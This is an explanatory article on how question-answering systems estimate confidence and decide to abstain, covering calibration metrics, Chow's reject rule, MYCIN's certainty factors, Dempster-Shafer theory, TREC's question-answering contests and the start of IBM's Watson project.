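# How AI systems recognise and admit what they do not know, from expert systems and IBM Watson to language models

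## Confidence, calibration and the decision not to answer

A question-answering system, a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language, can also report how likely its answer is to be right, or return no answer. Engineers have built these abilities into programs since the 1970s, first in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, and most recently in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users need to know which answers to rely on, and a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

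In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; the letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot that was unsure of that name could have hedged ("possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I am not sure"), and one that did not know it could have declined to answer by saying "I don't know" or asking where the user had come across the letters.

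Researchers call such replies hallucinations. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* defines them as plausible but false statements from a language model. In another of the article's examples, OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a short chunk of text such as a word or part of a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint that preceded the Nature paper, gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting model will finish the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date whether or not the training text contained the right one. Post-training then turns this predictor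 into an assistant. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the usual scoring by accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Abstention and refusal

The general term for declining to answer is abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language models, defines it broadly as "the refusal to answer a query". The survey treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial cases, such as a reply that begins "I can't answer the question" and then suggests an answer anyway. In its scheme, a system may decline because of the question itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, or a conflict between an answer and human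 values. The designer supplies a score between 0 and 1 for each ground, and the system abstains completely if any score is zero.

Human values differ from the other grounds for declining to answer. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the correct instructions, and greater certainty about them would only strengthen the case for refusing. Calibration and confidence have no bearing on that decision. They matter for abstention in the narrower sense, when a system declines because it judges that it does not know. The two kinds of refusal can look alike to a user. Wen and colleagues note that some studies detect abstentions by matching key words, and a phrase such as "I can't help with that" could indicate either kind.

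Even in the narrower sense, there are several ways not to know. Some questions have no answer that anyone could give, such as what a certain share will cost a year from now, or when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. Einstein won only one, so a good reply points out the false premise. Other questions have an answer that the system lacks. Researchers write such questions about events later than a model's training data, or about obscure people and places. Another model, or the same model with a search engine, might be able to answer them.

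When a question is ambiguous, a system can know every correct answer without knowing which one the user wants. "Who won the election?", for example, has many correct answers, depending on the place and the year. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reply to an ambiguous question as appropriate abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity, even if it then answers each possible reading. Answering each reading is often more useful than just saying "I don't know".

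Most test sets label the question, not the reason a particular model fails to answer it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that these labels are the same for every model, even though different models can fail on the same question for different reasons. The abbreviation PGGB, for example, could stand for several things, but a model that had seen the right expansion in training could at least have listed it.

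### Confidence, and two ways for it to be good

Confidence is a numerical estimate of how likely a system's answer is to be right. It can come from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, from a separate program trained to predict errors, or from the model's own words ("I'm 80% sure").

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 40%, and 16 of those are right. This system is perfectly calibrated, because the share of correct answers at each confidence level equals that confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show whether 90% was the proper figure.

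A system that gets 70 of the same 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence every time is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its confidence score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system with two levels of confidence has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 of these pairs and ties with the wrong one in 708, for an AUROC of 0.79. The system that always reports 70% confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5.

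Discrimination makes selective answering worthwhile. A system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold has a coverage (the share of questions it answers) and a selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). With a threshold of 50%, the two-level system has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. With no threshold, it answers every question at a risk of 30%. A threshold can't lower the constant system's risk, because it either lets all the answers through or blocks them all, and a random selection of them would still be wrong 30% of the time on average.

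### Scoring the confidence itself

A common way to put a number on calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are right, and cₖ their average confidence. A system that reported 90% every time and got 70 of 100 right would have an ECE of 0.2. Both systems above have an ECE of zero, so ECE does not measure discrimination. It also depends somewhat on how the evaluator chooses the bins, since overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin.

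The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. The two-level system scores 0.15 and the constant one 0.21, so the Brier score reflects a difference between them that the ECE does not.

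It has another useful property. Suppose an answer really has a probability q of being right, and the system reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system cannot change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy, and a scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some simple rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, a system that was 70% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70% and only 0.30 if it claimed certainty, so training against that penalty would teach it to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

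### When to answer

A user or an examiner often wants a decision as well as a number. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points, the error penalty. A system whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from giving it. This beats the zero points for abstaining exactly when

p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty the threshold is 0, and any answer that has a chance of being right is worth giving. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Some exams for people have used such penalties. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which gives a threshold of 20%, the success rate of blind guessing. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, also used a confidence threshold to decide whether to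 buzz.

An examiner can produce the same incentive without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point and an error earns nothing, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do in practice. They contrast an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

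The scores for the two-level system show how much the penalty changes:

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 questions | 100% | 30% | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Answer only the 60 at 90% confidence | 60% | 10% | 54 | 48 | 36 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the cautious policy scores 16 points lower, because the system would have answered 16 of the 40 skipped questions correctly. Declining such questions is called over-abstention, and some of it is unavoidable if the system is to avoid the 24 errors among the same 40 questions. The cautious policy scores higher once the penalty L exceeds two thirds, where the confidence threshold for answering reaches 40%. At L = 1, the total is right answers minus wrong ones, which on 100 questions equals the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.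 At L = 9, even answers that are right 90% of the time only break even.

When the penalty L is below two thirds, both systems do best by answering everything, so they score the same. At L = 1, the constant system's 70% confidence is still above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores 40, compared with 48 for the two-level system. At L = 3, 70% is below the threshold, so the constant system declines every question and scores 0, compared with 36 for the two-level system.

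### Chow's reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general form of this rule in a 1957 paper on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents (reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). VisionBib, under *General Character Recognition Issues*, lists it as the first work to introduce rejection into classification. Poor printing and electrical noise can make a character ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a pattern instead of identifying it. He assigned a penalty to every outcome and had the machine choose the decision with the lowest expected penalty. Different errors could carry different penalties. Chow remarked that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because a stray asterisk in a sum of money is easy to spot.

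In a second paper, published in 1970 when he was at IBM, Chow treated all errors as equally costly, which reduces the rule to one threshold. If a correct reading costs C, a rejection R and an error E, the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where

t = (R − C) / (E − C)

The examination rule is a special case in which a correct answer has a loss of −1, abstaining has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of L. This makes t equal to 1/(1 + L) and the threshold, 1 − t, equal to L/(1 + L).

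In the 1970 paper, Chow also proved that declining questions prevents the most errors per question at first, and steadily fewer as the system declines more. In the 100-question example, declining the 40 doubtful questions prevents 24 errors, or 0.6 per question. Declining the remaining 60 as well would prevent only 6 more, or 0.1 per question. He also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. This works because the chances of error predict the total. In the example, 40 answers with a 60% chance of error and 60 with a 10% chance should yield 24 + 6 = 30 errors, which matches the actual number.

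### When the probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. Chow's rule solves the problem when it does, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. But real systems have only estimates, and Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors.

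Poor calibration can lower the score a lot. Suppose the two-level system gives the same answers as before but reports 98% where it should say 90%, and 80% where it should say 40%. At L = 3, every answer now clears the 75% threshold, and the score drops from 36 to −20. The AUROC is still 0.79 because the order of the answers has not changed, and an engineer who noticed the problem could recover all 56 points by raising the threshold to 85%. Fumera and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, with a separate threshold for each class of pattern. Poor discrimination is harder to repair, because no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones when a system reports 70% for everything.

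Questions with no answer are a further difficulty. In principle the rule already covers them, because no answer can be right and an accurate confidence would be zero. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether confidence falls on such questions, using five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and calculating confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84, but it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones much less well, at 0.54 to 0.67. A simple classifier using only the words in the question scored 0.87 on the second task.

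The results were worse on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, and the models answered the faulty questions about as fluently as the sound ones. In a test with the smallest model, however, confidence did drop on questions about invented countries, giving an AUROC of 0.90. All five models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the leading chatbots.

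Wagner proposes a separate threshold for answerability, using a score computed from the model's internal activity. The aim was to keep answers to unanswerable questions under 15% and wrong answers under a generous 50%. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the pair of thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence.

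## Expert systems: certainty factors and the limits of a rule base

Chow's rule needs a probability for every possible answer. In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford University began building MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. Most of the probabilities that Chow's rule would need for this task were missing. MYCIN became one of the best-known expert systems, and *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of the project's papers, experiments and internal arguments.

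MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules from specialists in infectious disease, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. A separate part of the program applied them. Under one rule, if a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, the program concludes with a strength of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

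The program worked backwards from its goals, a method called backward chaining. To establish an organism's family, it looked up every rule whose conclusion concerned the family and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition concerned the organism's shape, shape became the next goal, and MYCIN looked for rules about that. When the rules could not settle a question, it asked the doctor, who could answer "unknown". Finally, it recommended drugs to cover all the organisms with enough evidence behind them, rather than picking a single best diagnosis.

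### How a certainty factor works

The strength of 0.8 in the rule above is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. The project's formal definition starts from two quantities. The measure of belief (MB) applies when a piece of evidence e makes a hypothesis h more probable, and the measure of disbelief (MD) applies when it makes h less probable:

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

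Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability after it. The certainty factor is MB − MD. If a test result raises the probability of an infection from 10% to 55%, it closes half the gap between 10% and 100%, so its certainty factor is 0.5. A result that lowers the probability from 10% to 5% has a certainty factor of −0.5.

In practice, hardly anyone calculated certainty factors. The chapter *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the team asked the doctors how much learning the premises increased their belief in a conclusion, and used the answer as the factor.

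A rule's conditions may be uncertain. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe applies the Enterobacteriaceae rule to an organism that is definitely gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these values, 0.6, as its certainty in the whole premise. It then multiplies that by the rule's certainty factor, 0.8, to give the conclusion a factor of 0.48.

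If any condition in a rule had a factor of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treated the condition as false and did not apply the rule. Shortliffe chose this cut-off by trial, to save the doctor's time. A sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, so without the cut-off the program would have kept asking questions that could hardly affect the result. The cut-off also gave MYCIN a working definition of ignorance, because the program counted an organism's identity as known only if the best-supported candidate had a factor above 0.2.

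When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

Suppose one rule supports streptococcus at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it. The result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, whichever rule is applied first. Two rules at 0.1 give only 0.19, just below the cut-off. But ten rules at 0.3 reach 0.97, so in a field where many rules bear on each hypothesis, nearly all the hypotheses could end up close to 1.

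Opposing evidence caused more trouble. MYCIN at first combined all the favourable evidence, combined all the unfavourable evidence, and subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, gives the case of eight or nine rules that together bring a hypothesis to 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, below the cut-off, so one objection could cancel any amount of support. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the subtraction with

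(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

for factors of opposite sign. The same hypothesis now stays above 0.99.

### What the evaluation tested

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected the cases from hospital records. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. Including MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

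Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, meaning equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, the actual treatments scored 57.5% and the student scored 30%. A majority of the raters accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, MYCIN had recommended penicillin alone, while many or most of the specialists preferred a combination of drugs. In every case, MYCIN and three of the faculty members covered the organism that turned out to be responsible, if it was treatable.

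The study used only ten cases, and MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was 52 acceptable ratings to 50. Still, the result puts its advice at about the level of specialists. It is much weaker evidence about the certainty factors, because the raters saw only prescriptions. The study did not check whether organisms with a factor of 0.8 were present more often than organisms with a factor of 0.4, let alone whether the factors were calibrated. The team also did not fit the factors to past results, which IBM later did with Watson's confidence scores.

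Another experiment suggests that MYCIN could have earned much the same ratings with quite different factors. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, also members of the project, reran the ten cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports how many of the ten cases changed:

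| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases where the treatment changed as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even with two intervals, when every positive factor was rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, seven patients would have received the same drugs. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so a treatment can still be right when there is considerable confusion about the cause. This was reassuring for MYCIN's users, but it also means that good prescriptions are weak evidence that the certainty factors were accurate.

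### The probabilistic critique

In 1976 Adams showed, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, that much of the certainty-factor method was ordinary probability theory with unstated assumptions. The rule x + y(1 − x) follows from the definition of MB if two pieces of evidence are independent both in the whole population and among people without the disease. The matching rule for MD requires independence among people with the disease.

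Those assumptions leave experts little freedom to choose the numbers. Suppose a disease affects one patient in eleven, and one finding has a factor of 0.7. Adams calculated that a second finding can have a factor of no more than about 0.04 if it is independent of the first, both in the population and among those with the disease. A higher factor would push the probability of the disease above 1. The specialists who wrote MYCIN's rules did not observe this limit.

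Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. Each factor is the fraction of the remaining gap to certainty that the evidence closes, so the first hypothesis gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, even though the first is still more probable. The factor measures a change in belief, but MYCIN used it as a measure of the resulting belief. Equal starting probabilities would remove the problem. The designers argued that an organism's identity has so many candidates that all the starting probabilities are small, which makes the factor nearly equal to the probability. But MYCIN used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 50% or more.

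David Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), found that the original definition did not fit the combining rule, and looked for one that did. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Heckerman set

CF = 1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is smaller

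In probability theory, the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence multiply if the evidence is independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A certainty factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Their product is 5, which converts back to 0.8, exactly the result of MYCIN's rule. Van Melle's formula for opposing evidence also agrees with probability theory.

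Heckerman's reading fixes the arithmetic but changes what the number means. A factor of 0.8 now multiplies the odds by five, which raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 36%. Under the original definition, the same factor raises it to 82%. A doctor who saw 0.8 on the screen could not have told which definition applied, and under neither does it mean an 80% chance that the hypothesis is right.

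The independence assumption was also a practical problem. In a 1976 memo, Clancey made up three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain and many clouds each count slightly for rain (0.1), and summer counts heavily against it (−0.9). With all three present, the original formula gave −0.71. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean more in summer, when neither is common. No formula can recover that from the three separate numbers, because it depends on how the clues occur together, so someone has to write another rule for the combination.

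In an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Shortliffe had set out many of the same weaknesses and five alternative models. The team used none of the alternatives in MYCIN, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already performing well. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "flawed" and describes them as heuristics that mix likelihood with importance. *Pseudomonas* received extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That may be sensible medicine, but it makes the confidence depend partly on how harmful an error would be. Chow's rule keeps confidence and harm separate, so a user can change one without affecting the other.

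Adams agreed that MYCIN worked, but thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The designers similarly explained that many conclusions depended on a single rule, so the program made little use of the formula for combining rules. The method could therefore fail in a program with long chains or many overlapping rules. Even so, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, records that it became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks instead. These are diagrams whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. A belief network can represent two symptoms as having a shared cause, so that they are not counted as independent evidence.

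### Ignorance and balanced evidence

A certainty factor of zero could mean either that MYCIN had no evidence about a hypothesis or that the evidence for and against it cancelled out. The difference matters to a doctor deciding what to do next, since a test may be very informative in the first case but merely add to the conflict in the second.

The mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that several possibilities are equally likely. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, explain it with a patient who has jaundice from one of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Each piece of evidence distributes a total belief of 1, and it may assign belief to a group of causes without dividing it among them. Evidence of strength 0.6 that the disease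 is in the liver puts 0.6 on the pair "hepatitis or cirrhosis". The other 0.4 goes to the whole set of four, without favouring any of them. With no evidence, all the belief stays on the whole set, whereas an ordinary probability of 25% for each cause would suggest that the doctor had grounds for thinking them equally likely.

The theory combines two findings by multiplying each amount of belief from the first by each amount from the second. Each amount belongs to a group of causes, and the product goes to the causes that both groups share. If a second finding puts 0.7 on "not hepatitis", the product 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 goes to cirrhosis, the only cause that fits both findings. If two groups share no cause, the theory discards their product and scales up the rest to total 1. If both findings support exactly the same hypothesis, the calculation reduces to MYCIN's x + y(1 − x).

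Each hypothesis gets an interval. Its lower end is the belief committed to the hypothesis, and its upper end is 1 minus the belief committed against it. Suppose one finding supports hepatitis at 0.6 and another opposes it at 0.6. The contradictory product, 0.36, is discarded, and rescaling the rest gives 0.375 for hepatitis, 0.375 against it and 0.25 uncommitted, so the interval runs from 0.375 to 0.625. With no evidence, it runs from 0 to 1. MYCIN would have reported zero both for this conflicting evidence and for no evidence.

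Gordon and Shortliffe did not build the theory into MYCIN. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, it would probably need simplifying before a computer could handle it, because four causes form 15 possible groups and each further cause roughly doubles the number. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that discarding contradictions can also produce misleading results. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions under the rule makes the tumour certain. The conflict may well mean that a doctor is mistaken or that the true cause is missing from the list, but rescaling hides it. The theory assumes that one of the listed causes is responsible, though it can express complete ignorance about which one.

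### When "not found" becomes "no"

MYCIN's rules could distinguish a lack of evidence for something from evidence against it. A test called NOTSAME succeeded if the certainty factor for, say, streptococcus was 0.2 or less, while a test called THOUGHTNOT succeeded only if the factor was below −0.2. With no information about an organism, NOTSAME succeeded and THOUGHTNOT failed, so whoever wrote a rule had to choose the right test.

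Many databases and logic programs treat any basic fact that they cannot derive from their records as false. People read an airline timetable the same way. It lists the flights that exist, so a traveller who finds no Tuesday flight to Lima concludes that there is none. Raymond Reiter called this the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). In the same year, Keith Clark's *Negation as Failure* analysed the version used by the programming language Prolog, in which a program answers "no" to a question after every attempt to prove "yes" has failed. Clark showed that this reasoning is valid if the rules are complete, so that "if" in effect means "if and only if".

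The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a timetable, but in a medical record, a missing entry for an allergy may only mean that nobody asked. Reiter also noticed that the assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose a record states that a patient is allergic to penicillin or to tetracycline, without saying which. A program cannot prove either allergy, so it denies both and contradicts the record. Such a system cannot answer "I don't know", so it gives a confident "no" when it lacks information.

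People also answer "no" because they don't know of something, but they do so more selectively. Allan Collins and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975) and built some of what they found into SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography. SCHOLAR treated a list as complete only if it was marked as complete. For other questions, it could use what they called a lack-of-knowledge inference, which amounts to "if that were true, I would probably know it".

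The inference depends on how much the program has stored about the subject and how important the missing fact would be. Suppose a student asks whether Uruguay is a major oil producer, and SCHOLAR has no entry for this. It lists oil as an important product of Venezuela, so oil is the kind of product it records for countries. If it also holds many less important facts about Uruguay, the absence of oil is good evidence that the answer is no. If it holds almost nothing about Uruguay, or the question is about a minor crop, the missing entry is weak evidence, and SCHOLAR should reply that it does not know.

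This is a simple estimate of the limits of a system's own knowledge, which later systems try to learn from data. In SCHOLAR, the estimate relied on importance tags that people attached by hand. If someone had forgotten to enter a major fact about a country that was otherwise described in detail, the inference would have made SCHOLAR more confident of the wrong answer.

### Cases outside the rules

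MYCIN's designers knew that its rules covered only part of medicine. Shortliffe wrote that the program's list of clinical parameters would fully describe a patient's condition only if it included everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present". By the designers' later count, MYCIN held the names of 120 organisms, and its rules linked 25 of them directly to evidence. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems that fit a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary covers the whole problem. It adds that a missing concept is much harder to correct than a missing measurement or a faulty rule. Overlapping rules can make up for a faulty one, but they all draw on the same vocabulary.

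The rules also left out most of the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's links between findings and diagnoses rest on a deeper understanding of disease that the rules do not state. One rule, for instance, advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that a life-threatening infection may justify an exception.

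John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a starker example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a program performs like an expert within its field but fails badly and without warning just outside it.

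Certainty factors could not warn that a disease was missing from MYCIN's rules, because the program calculated them entirely from those rules. If a case was so unfamiliar that no organism scored above 0.2, MYCIN would at least treat the identity as unknown. But a disease missing from the rules can have the same symptoms as one they cover. For example, some common painkillers occasionally cause a form of meningitis with fever and a stiff neck. If a program's rules covered only infections, those signs would raise the factors for bacteria and viruses just as they do in an infected patient, and a score of 0.8 would look the same in both cases.

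## IBM Watson and the question-answering contests before it

MYCIN's designers had few records to check its certainty factors against. Programs that find answers in written text are easier to check, because an examiner can prepare hundreds of questions with known answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing programs this way in 1999, when it added a question-answering contest to its yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Entrants ran their programs on a large collection of news articles and a list of questions such as "Who invented the paper clip?"

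At first, every question had an answer somewhere in the articles, and a program could offer up to five answers to each. It earned one point if its first answer was right, half a point if it got the question right only on its second, and so on down to a fifth of a point for the fifth. An extra guess could raise a program's score but never lower it, so programs had no reason to hold one back.

### Questions with no answer

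In 2001, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, the organisers stopped guaranteeing that the articles contained an answer. A program was supposed to return "NIL" if it determined that the answer was missing. NIST's *Main Task* (2002), a web page about the test data, lists 49 questions for which NIL was the correct response, about a tenth of the test. NIST could not be certain that these questions had no answer in the articles, because it relied on people having searched and found none. Entrants found correct answers in the articles to some other questions for which NIST's staff had found none.

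NIL meant that the articles contained no answer, which is different from "I don't know". If they did contain one, NIL scored zero like any other error. Voorhees reported in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, an analysis of the 2002 contest, that many programs still returned NIL when they had only failed to find an answer. That year, 46 of the 500 questions had no known answer. The winning program, from the Texas company Language Computer Corporation, correctly returned NIL for 37 of them, but also returned it for 27 questions that had an answer. Most of the other leading programs were much less reliable.

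### Scoring the order of the answers

The 2002 contest allowed one answer per question and required each program to list its 500 responses in order, from most to least confident. Voorhees explained that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than a "Don't know", so a program has to recognise when it has found the right one. NIST measured this ability with the confidence-weighted score:

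Score = (1 / Q) × Σᵢ (cᵢ / i)

Here Q is the number of questions, and cᵢ is the number of right answers among the first i on the list. With four questions, for example, the order matters as much as the number of right answers:

| Responses, most confident first | Right answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 2 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4) / 4 | 0.79 |
| wrong, wrong, right, right | 2 | (0/1 + 0/2 + 1/3 + 2/4) / 4 | 0.21 |
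| wrong, right, right, right | 3 | (0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 | 0.48 |

Similarly, in the contest itself, an entry called exactanswer finished ahead of one called pris2002 despite having 19 fewer right answers. The table gives the results for four of the five leading groups. The last two columns show the score each would have averaged with its answers in random order, and the score it would have received with every right answer ahead of every wrong one.

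| Entry | Right answers | Score | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corporation | 83.0% | 0.856 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| exactanswer | 54.2% | 0.691 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| pris2002 | 58.0% | 0.610 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| IBM | 35.8% | 0.588 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

pris2002's order was hardly better than a random one. IBM's program answered little more than a third of the questions correctly, but its order raised its score about 60% of the way from what a random order would have earned to what a perfect order would have earned. The winner won mainly because of how many questions it answered correctly.

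Most programs based the order partly on the type of question, since some types are easier than others. A few groups used questions from earlier years to learn which features of an answer predicted that it was right. IBM later did the same for Watson on a much larger scale.

With 500 questions, the confidence-weighted score gives a right answer in first place on the list about 3,400 times as much weight as one in last place. This made the score sensitive to disputes over whether a single answer was right, so Voorhees had three people judge each question and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings varied slightly more between judges than they would have if NIST had just counted right answers. But no two entries whose scores differed by 0.07 or more changed places, so exactanswer's lead over pris2002 was probably not due to the choice of judge.

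The score also depends only on order, so it measures discrimination, not calibration. A program could win without producing a percentage, but to play Jeopardy!, IBM needed a number it could compare with a threshold.

### A harder test

On the American quiz show Jeopardy!, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject. After the host reads a clue, the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a computer would have to answer about 70% of the clues in three seconds or less each, and get more than 80% of those answers right.

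The group first spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT, the program IBM had developed for TREC. On 500 Jeopardy! clues, PIQUANT got 13% right. Among the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it got only 47% right.

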